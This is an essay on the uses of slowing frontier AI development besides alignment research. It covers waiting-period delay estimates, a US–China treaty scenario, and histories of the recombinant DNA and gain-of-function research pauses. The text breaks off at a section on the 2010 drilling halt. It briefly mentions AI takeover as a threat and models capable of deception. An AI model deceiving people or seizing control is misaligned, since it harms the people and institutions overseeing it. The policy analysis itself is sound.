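# What Slowing AI Development Buys Besides Alignment Research

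## The claim that extra time has uses other than alignment research

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and lately the heads of some AI companies have proposed slowing the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. Their usual reason is to get more alignment research done, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, before AI becomes too powerful to correct. Most of the proposals also describe other uses for the extra time. Governments could hire people who understand the technology, countries could negotiate agreements, and workers and schools could adjust to the systems they already have. It is unclear whether people would use the time this way, but past halts to other technologies and the short history of AI policy offer some evidence.

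### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. The definition is relative because a fixed threshold soon covers too many models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, identifies the most capable models by the number of operations used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of new models above fixed thresholds like this will grow by more each year. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

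Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier AI becomes more capable. A pause, or moratorium, is a complete stop to a defined activity for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Pacing, a term that came into use in 2026, is a slowdown that lets development continue at a limited rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *How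 to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. One form of pacing is the waiting period, a set time during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones.

### What the time is supposed to be for

People propose about six uses for the extra time besides alignment research. One is building regulatory capacity, which is the staff, expertise, legal powers, access and money that a government needs to write and enforce rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Another is developing verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.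 International treaties depend on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but leave today's AI applications in use. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

Security here mostly means protecting model weights from theft. Public deliberation means giving people outside the companies a say in how society uses AI. Social adaptation means adjusting jobs, schools and laws to systems already in use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, was referring to several of these when he told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*, 2026). Axios listed problems from his group's proposal, including governments with too little time to work out policy, power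 concentrated in a few companies and countries, and mass job loss.

Some of these jobs have to wait for others. A government has little reason to sign a treaty limiting compute before anyone can check the other side's data centres, and a regulator without legal access to a company cannot tell whether the company's security is adequate. Each job has a lead time, the time from the decision to build an institution, rule or tool until it works. When one job has to wait for another, their lead times add up, so a slowdown long enough for either alone may be too short for both.

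### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models, by contrast, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If a slowdown gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He adds that the extra time would have a second use, because society must have a say in how it uses the technology and needs time to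 deliberate. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, and questions whether the industry should be setting the pace at all.

The comparison with bacteria explains why alignment researchers may have had little use for extra time in 2023, but it does much less to explain why a legislature would have had no use for it. A government can start hiring engineers into a ministry or drafting powers of inspection before researchers have a deceptive model to study in the laboratory. If the non-technical uses are real, some of them were available in 2023, and the question Amodei raised about the early pause proposals already had a partial answer.

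Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher known for his work at OpenAI, objected in July 2026 that advocates of a pause have no clear thesis about what the time is for beyond alignment. The essayist Scott Alexander had raised a similar doubt about one kind of pause in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 account of a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed an open letter asking for one. Most people expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model, so the pause might not have delayed them. When it ended, developers could have taken advantage of six months of chip improvements all at once, a problem known as overhang. Alexander accepted that the months might help people prepare socially and politically, but such preparation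 "depends on some kind of plan", which the simple pause lacked.

Despite his doubt, Alexander was willing to consider a pause that lasted just until a new monitoring agency was running. David Manheim, one of the debaters, wanted such an agency, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Alexander would also consider a pause timed for just before AI becomes dangerous. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, wrote to him that most people in her movement want a long one anyway, in which either alignment research succeeds or effective regulation comes into force.

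Other advocates reject the demand for a plan. They compare the situation to a house fire, which people put out before deciding whether to go on living in the house. Some of them do have uses in mind for the time, such as better collective decision-making and new rights against automated decisions, but they think everyone should have a part in choosing and that this will take a while. The analogy supports acting urgently, but it is weaker on what follows, because a halt to AI, unlike an extinguished fire, would need continuous enforcement by people with expertise and access. Those people are a large part of what the extra time is meant to provide, so at least that much planning has to come before the halt or alongside it.

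### Money, calendar time and evidence

Tasks differ in what holds them up, and a slowdown helps with only some of the obstacles.

Some tasks are limited by money. A company can harden its data centres faster if it hires more security engineers, and a research group can test more designs for monitoring equipment if it has a larger grant. This work can proceed at full speed without a slowdown in AI development. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, writes that technology for monitoring data centres under a treaty would take one to two years to prepare, and that he had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. A government that declines to fund such work while AI is advancing quickly has no obvious reason to start once a slowdown makes it less urgent.

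Other tasks need calendar time, and extra money shortens them only a little. Parliaments take time to ratify treaties, new agency staff have to serve out their notice elsewhere and then learn the job, and buildings take time to construct. Even the AI industry, with so much money to spend, faces such delays. Larger computing projects take longer to go from start to use, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A slowdown is most clearly useful for this kind of work, provided someone has started it.

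Some tasks need evidence from more advanced systems. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that more capable models begin to show problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as those that arise in swarms of agents or over very long tasks. Nobody can write a good testing standard for behaviour that no existing system shows, and a complete halt stops the supply of this evidence. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues against pausing too early because safety efforts would have little leverage at that point and the pause would keep people from learning when the critical period begins. He prefers limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more. The AI Futures Project also values later time more highly than earlier time, partly because more capable AIs could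 help with alignment and governance.

The argument from evidence is easy to take too far, though. Much of what a society needs to know about AI concerns systems it already has, and their effects on schools or hiring take years to show up. People would go on using those systems during a pause on new models, so this evidence would keep coming in.

### When time counts as bought

Work counts as a use of the extra time only if people would not have done it as soon without the slowdown. A law passed during a moratorium may fail this test, because officials may have been drafting it for years. For AI, "soon" has to be measured relative to the technology rather than by date, since a slowdown delays the arrival of new capabilities.

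A little notation makes the test easier to apply. Let work begin at date S with lead time L, so that it is ready at S + L. Let T be the date when AI reaches the capability that the work is meant to prepare for, and let D be the delay that a slowdown adds. The delay makes the difference between being ready and being late when

T < S + L ≤ T + D.

If S + L falls before T, the work would be ready in time without the slowdown. If it falls after T + D, the work is late either way, but the slowdown makes it less late.

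The starting date, S, can also change. The alarm that leads to a moratorium may push a legislature to start work it would otherwise have put off, in which case even a short stop can do a lot of good. Or the stop may relieve the pressure, and the legislature may turn to other business and push S back by as much as D or more. An advocate who counts only the months of delay leaves out this effect, which may well matter more than the delay itself.

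### How much time a waiting period yields

D is often smaller than it looks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models. He committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quantified both in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

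Lifland measures delay to two milestones: the full automation of AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the first as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expect this in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field.

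| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
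| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

Although a wait applies to every new model, the delays do not add up to years, because research continues with the best model already in use, which, as Gould and Bostock explain, is only slightly behind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model would let a company do research at 2 times the speed of an unaided team, and the previous model allows 1.8 times. Over a 60-day wait, the company does 108 days' worth of unaided work instead of 120. With the new model, it then does the missing 12 days' worth in 6 days, so the 60-day wait sets its research back by 6 days.

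The loss grows when each model is much better than the last. If the new model allows 4 times the unaided speed and the old one only 2, the same wait loses 30 days of progress. Six 60-day waits total 360 days but, at these rates, lose between 36 and 180 days of progress. The total loss can therefore exceed the length of a single wait and still be far less than the combined length of all six. The later milestone slips by more because the company goes through more waits before reaching it and the gaps between models widen.

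The six-week delay to a pretraining run has so little effect because pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, is one of many steps. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and the run benefits from what they learn. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and both sets come from one family of models, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also assumed, generously by his own account, that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that advanced in small steps might avoid part of the wait. Gould and Bostock observe that even the generous figures are far from the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

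In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that the runaway phase of AI progress would be delayed by about a year if, from January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. They do not think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it for a non-technical purpose, putting a more durable policy in place.

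Suppose work on the monitoring technology starts in January 2027 and takes 18 months, the middle of Alexander's range. The equipment would be ready at the start of July 2028. If AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive at the end of 2027 without a delay, a five-month delay would move that to the end of May 2028, a month before the equipment is ready. A one-year delay would leave six months to spare. The treaty that would put the equipment to use has its own lead time, which this example leaves out.

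### A plan for a longer slowdown

The fullest answer to Achiam's objection is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which was published in July 2026, the same month as the objection. The project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause new training runs, take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (the project thinks they could find 98.5% of them), and move them into data centres that each side may audit. Training then resumes, with AI research open to all and a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use it to work on alignment and much else, while a "citizen's dividend" supports people who have lost their jobs. Superintelligence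 arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project does not want to go much slower than that, because treaties break down, hidden chips could in time produce a dangerous system, and better technology makes cheating easier. The *short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* contrasts this with Plan S, a complete halt, which the project prefers only to the extent that the agreement looks stable and more capable AIs would add little to safety early on. Ten extra years would satisfy the test above for nearly any institution, but Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario, and that the slowdown would feel faster than any period in history.

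### What becomes of moratoria

Plan A depends on governments keeping a slowdown going for about as long as it is useful and then easing it in stages. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, doubted that they could control the length that well. He divided moratoria on technologies into those that authorities soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. The short ones included the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The lasting ones included the 1958 halt to nuclear testing above ground, which states later wrote into a treaty, and the bans on human cloning. A temporary measure can also become permanent. Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

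Barnett was concerned about the harm an indefinite ban on AI might do. His distinction between short and indefinite moratoriums also matters for how the extra time is used, because time can be wasted under either, for different reasons. Authorities may lift a short moratorium before anyone has built anything. An indefinite one leaves plenty of time but removes the deadline, and with it much of the reason to hurry.

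There are therefore four questions to ask about a moratorium besides how long it lasted. The first is what people set out to build in the time. If there is no answer, the moratorium is of the kind that Achiam and Alexander complained about. The second is how long the work took, from the decision until the thing functioned. The third is who had the money and the duty to do it, and by what date. Announcements of moratoriums often include good intentions, but a budget line with a deadline is rarer and easier to check. The fourth is what was left five years later, or what is left now if the case is recent. An agency that lost its staff after two years, or a rule that the next government repealed, may have been real when the moratorium ended and still be of no use when the next technology arrives.

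## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014

Barnett's examples of short moratoria included two from biology. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, often different species. Forty years later the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research on viruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was closely involved in both pauses, which ended with rules for resuming the work. Laboratories still follow the rules from the 1970s. Officials applied the later rules to only three research proposals in almost five years, and the government has since ordered a replacement.

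### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Scientists first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972, and within a year some were worried about it. The usual host for the new DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, for advice, and he assembled a committee. In July 1974 its eleven members published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The signatories admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

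They also proposed work to be done during the halt. They asked the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. The government established the committee in October 1974. They called as well for an international meeting in early 1975 to review the whole question.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 16 journalists watching. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant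 DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of the experiment. They described four levels of risk and listed some experiments that nobody should do yet, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They expected to revise these recommendations as knowledge improved, and asked scientists to use the statement as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes.

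The original moratorium lasted about seven months, but the American guidelines took another sixteen. The interim rules from Asilomar barely covered the gap. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" by the spring of 1976. Opponents in several towns were also threatening to obtain local bans if federal standards did not appear soon.

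### The NIH guidelines

The new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar. All fourteen of its original members were scientists. They worked through three versions of the guidelines and settled on one in December 1975. The chairman, Hans Stetten, telephoned Fredrickson with the news and came back visibly disappointed to tell the others that the director wanted a public hearing. Fredrickson held it in February 1976, made some changes, and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

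For each kind of experiment, the guidelines specified two types of containment. Physical containment covered the building, equipment and working practices, and had four levels, P1 to P4. Biological containment meant using organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory, and had three levels, EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What it involved |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
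| P2 | Further precautions, above all safety cabinets for certain tasks |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory, so that little could drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that staff reached into through gloves, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
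| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked in animals |

A researcher looked up the planned experiment in the guidelines, found the P and EK levels it required, and took the plan to the university's biosafety committee. Some experiments also needed NIH approval, and the guidelines prohibited others altogether. Using a weaker organism was a separate safeguard in case someone made a mistake and the organism escaped the building. A new NIH office administered the guidelines.

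NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, and most of the instructions in the guidelines used the word "should". But it funded most of the affected research and could withhold grants from a university that ignored the rules. The other federal agencies that supported such work soon adopted the same guidelines.

### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from infection experts, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. In June 1977, such experts met at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Their conclusion applied to most recombinant DNA experiments, since most used K-12.

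NIH still needed eighteen months to act on it. The 1976 guidelines were meant to be revised often but included no procedure for doing so. The committee published a draft in September 1977, NIH held a two-day hearing in December, and specialists met again to consider viruses and plant diseases. A second draft came out in July 1978. NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people, and the health department held another hearing in September. Meanwhile, two groups of plaintiffs had sued NIH, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and the other to block a study meant to assess the risks. Fredrickson describes the guidelines as practically frozen for two and a half years. The delay mostly inconvenienced researchers, since the new evidence was reassuring. If it had been alarming, NIH would have had no better procedure for tightening the rules, although an emergency might have made people act faster.

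The revision of December 1978 lowered the containment levels for many experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also added the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it for comment at least 30 days before a meeting, and the committee would vote on it in public. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reported in 1983 that NIH had revised the rules about every three months since the 1978 revision, usually to relax them. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had used the technique for a decade, and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard.

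The experimental work on risk, the committee's first job under the Berg letter, took much longer than writing the guidelines. NIH supported at least one such study before 1978, but it did not publish a proposed plan for a full programme until April 1979, nearly five years after the letter and four months after the guidelines were first substantially loosened. Experts at Falmouth had reached their conclusion by combining old and new information about bacteria, much of which had little to do with the pause. The moratorium may have helped by leading people to consult the right specialists, though they might have done so sooner.

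### What the scientists left out

Neither the Berg letter nor the Asilomar statement mentions weapons. The public had little part in either, apart from the journalists and a few lawyers at the conference. NIH added two nonscientists to its committee in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The 1978 revision expanded the committee to 25 voting members and required at least six of them to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required every university biosafety committee to include two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

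Companies were harder to regulate. The Asilomar participants foresaw that large-scale industrial use might cause serious trouble in the longer term, but they proposed no rules specifically for companies, and the 1976 guidelines applied only to institutions that received federal money. In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the guidelines to everyone. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that this would require a new law. Talbot counts 16 bills on the subject that year, while Fredrickson counts 12 in the Congress of 1977–78. More than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either house.

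Talbot attributes the failure to disagreement over the provisions. In Fredrickson's more detailed account, some advocates wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules, and others vehemently opposed this. Leading scientists had paid little attention until February 1977, when NIH invited them to read passages from one of the bills, including its heavy penalties. They and their organisations then appealed strongly to Congress, and legislators gradually lost interest over the next two years, roughly as Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. The Falmouth conclusion came during this period and presumably made a law seem less urgent.

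Timing may also have mattered, because the moratorium had been over for two years when a senator introduced the first bill, so researchers no longer needed anything from Congress to resume work. They had needed the NIH guidelines, at least to make their position secure. Starting in 1980, companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, and by 1983 NIH had registered biosafety committees at 51 of them.

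### The Cambridge board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did bind private companies. In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and the city council held two crowded hearings about it. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to create a board to study the question. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

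The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents from different walks of life as members and made the city's health commissioner the chair. He explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also considered a panel of scientists, but the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. The members could hire consultants with his approval and ask the universities for laboratory plans.

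Talbot lists the members as a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a hospital nurse, an engineer, a practising physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, but Sullivan's letter describes the physician as certified in infectious diseases. Fredrickson thought this expertise had been missing when scientists wrote the national guidelines.

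The members met twice a week for four months and ran their sessions like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In December they agreed that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some added conditions. On 7 February 1977 the council, which had split almost evenly seven months earlier, passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board.

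Under the ordinance, the NIH guidelines applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. Anyone working at P3 had to use organisms of at least EK2, and nobody could do experiments that NIH considered too hazardous for that combination. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, watch for signs that organisms had escaped into laboratory workers, and put a community representative on their biosafety committees. NIH adopted a similar requirement for community representatives almost two years later. A permanent city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. If NIH moved a type of experiment to a lower level of containment, this committee had to approve the change before it took effect in Cambridge. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their premises.

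In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial research and manufacturing and required the firms involved to pay for a professional enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for annual permits and community representatives. Several other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the NIH guidelines compulsory.

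Seven months is very quick for a law of this kind, and it is a poor guide to how long public deliberation takes in general. The board started with technical rules that NIH had spent well over a year writing, and had to decide whether they were good enough for the city. That is a much narrower question than the ones in Britain's later public debate on genetically modified crops. The moratorium was about the right length for a question of that size, since it was still in place when the board finished its report.

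### The funding pause of 2014

The 2014 pause also followed a voluntary one. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) recounts that in 2011 two government-funded teams altered an avian influenza virus so that it could spread between mammals, and that scientists suspended such work on that virus in 2012–13. The immediate cause of the 2014 pause was a set of lapses that summer at federal laboratories, where staff mishandled live anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. The lapses did not involve gain-of-function experiments, but they made officials doubt whether laboratories were safe enough for such experiments.

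On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would provide no new funds for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), of which NIH is part, explained the terms in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Researchers on government contracts had to stop, while the government asked those with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

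NIH first identified 18 projects and later put the number at 21. Shea points out that this was a small number, given that NIH's infectious disease institute alone had issued 1,008 grants in 2013. By the end of the pause NIH had exempted 10 of the 21 projects, so researchers had stopped 11 for the full period. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the journal Science later quoted NIH director Francis Collins as saying that those 11 were "probably obsolete".

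The pause affected somewhat more research than these numbers cover. KCUR (2014) reported that one influenza researcher complained that NIH had told her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating viruses. HHS said the next month that such surveillance should continue. Even in 2016, a scientist told the government's advisers that many researchers had stopped work because they were unsure whether the pause applied to them.

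HHS intended the process to take 12 months and gave the main job to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts. The board first had to set out how to weigh the risks and benefits, and it approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* in May 2015. NIH commissioned the assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which examined laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and the possible benefits of the research. Gryphon presented its results in January 2016, according to NSABB's minutes from that month, after the 12-month target had passed.

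The NSABB unanimously approved its final report on 24 May 2016 (NSABB 2016). The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. This was work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and existing policies did not cover all of it. The board recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review each proposal before the government funded it, and that privately funded research receive equivalent oversight. It set out eight general principles rather than a list of forbidden experiments. One was that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well. The board also wanted the policy to change as knowledge improved, on the model of the recombinant DNA guidelines.

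In the public comments that day, a speaker from the University of Maryland said that university biosafety officers were already overworked and would need resources if the government gave them new duties. One of Gryphon's scientists warned that monitoring altered viruses during a project would take expertise, time and money. The chairman, Samuel Stanley, was more worried about the pause itself, which he thought might be discouraging young scientists from the field. He urged the government to replace it with the new oversight as quickly as possible.

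The government took another nineteen months, about half of the 38-month pause, to turn the advice into a policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance to departments in January 2017, and HHS published its own framework on 19 December, when NIH also lifted the pause. Because the pause was to last until a policy existed, officials could miss the 12-month target without losing any powers. The delay burdened a small number of researchers, and about half of their projects had exemptions.

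### The 2017 framework and what followed

Under the framework, an HHS agency considering a research proposal had to decide whether the scientists could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or virulent and capable of causing a severe pandemic. If the agency decided they could, it referred the proposal to a group of experts from across the department, who assessed the risks and benefits and gave advice that the agency did not have to follow.

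Collins told reporters the framework was "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and critic of such experiments, called the framework a small step forward because there would at least be a formal review. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, objected that reviewers did not have to find that the benefits outweighed the risks.

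The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). By September 2022, HHS had reviewed three proposals under it. Two were projects that NIH had funded in 2013 and then paused, so only one was new. The reviewers found the new one acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

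The low number might be correct, since the definition is narrow, excludes surveillance and much vaccine work, and may describe very few experiments. But agencies might also have been failing to refer proposals. GAO could not rule this out, because HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and officials could interpret it differently. The auditors also wanted HHS to tell the public more about who conducted the reviews and how. They found little federal oversight of privately funded work, seven years after NSABB had recommended such oversight. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reports that the department's inspector general separately concluded that NIH needed to improve its oversight.

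In May 2024 the White House science office issued a single policy to replace the 2017 framework and older rules on research open to misuse, and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the office 120 days to revise or replace it. The 120 days ended in early September. In the meantime, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend that support elsewhere.

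GAO's *High Risk Research* (January 2026) describes the suspension as lasting until the new policy is in place, and still lists the 2017 guidance among the federal policies for this kind of research. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out the 2023 audit's recommendations. More than eleven years after the first funding pause began, researchers were in a second one, again waiting for the government to write a policy.

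### Why the results differed

Scientists had a large part in designing both sets of rules, so who wrote them does not explain much of the difference in how well they lasted. The advisers of 2014–16 consulted more widely, hearing from ethicists and the public, and they had a commissioned study that considered deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar statement omitted. Who wrote the rules may have had more effect on whom they covered. The molecular biologists wrote for laboratories like their own, whereas a board of Cambridge residents, who had no laboratories, recommended conditions that the council could apply to everyone in the city.

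The government relied on funding conditions both times, so they cannot explain the difference either. They do explain a weakness the two cases share. NIH can attach conditions only to its own money, so private companies were outside the rules in 1976 and still largely outside them in 2023. This gap would matter much more for AI, because private companies build most frontier models with their own funds. A government that wanted to control them would need legal powers closer to those of Cambridge's health commissioner, who could close a laboratory.

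Less than three years after the Berg letter, experts could say that the organism used in most recombinant DNA experiments was harmless, which allowed NIH to relax many of its rules. A comparable finding is unlikely for gain-of-function research, because the altered virus is different in each project and increased danger may be the property scientists are studying. A few years without an accident are also weak evidence of safety if the feared accident is rare and enormous. Experts still disagree about the research's benefits and harms. Of the eight whom GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, four thought the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments and four disagreed. Seven could identify no outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, while the eighth was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. AI seems closer to gain-of-function research than to recombinant DNA, because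 evidence that one model is safe may not hold for a more capable successor.

Most of the scientists directly affected by each pause wanted it to end, but there were far more of them in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA was useful to a whole discipline, and researchers who disliked a particular containment level had good reason to propose a change. Their proposals gave the NIH committee regular practice at revising its own rules. The 2017 framework affected so few people that HHS reviewed fewer than one proposal a year. Officials had little opportunity to find out whether it worked, and hardly anyone outside government needed it to work better. This difference in use, together with the early evidence of safety, seems to best explain why the older system lasted and the newer one did not, although two cases are too few to separate the causes. The comparison also makes the older system look somewhat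 better than it was, because the researchers who proposed changes mostly wanted looser rules, and NIH never had to tighten them over the objections of a whole profession.

Like the 2014 pause, the AI pause that Scott Alexander suggested would end when a condition was met, in this case that a monitoring agency was running. Such a condition ensures that a halt lasts long enough for the work to be done, but someone has to decide when it is met. The 2014 pause ended in 2017 once HHS had published a framework, before anyone had reviewed a proposal under it. The condition for an AI pause could instead require that the agency's inspectors be in their posts, have legal access to the companies, and have completed a set number of inspections.

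## The 2010 halt to deepwater drilling

The US government's 2010 halt to deepwater drilling came with a list of work to do and dates for doing it, both of which Alexander found lacking in the simple six-month AI pause. Officials ended the halt after about four and a half months, seven weeks early. It followed the largest marine oil spill in US history, which would have led to some reforms even if drilling had continued.

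### From the blowout to the first new permit

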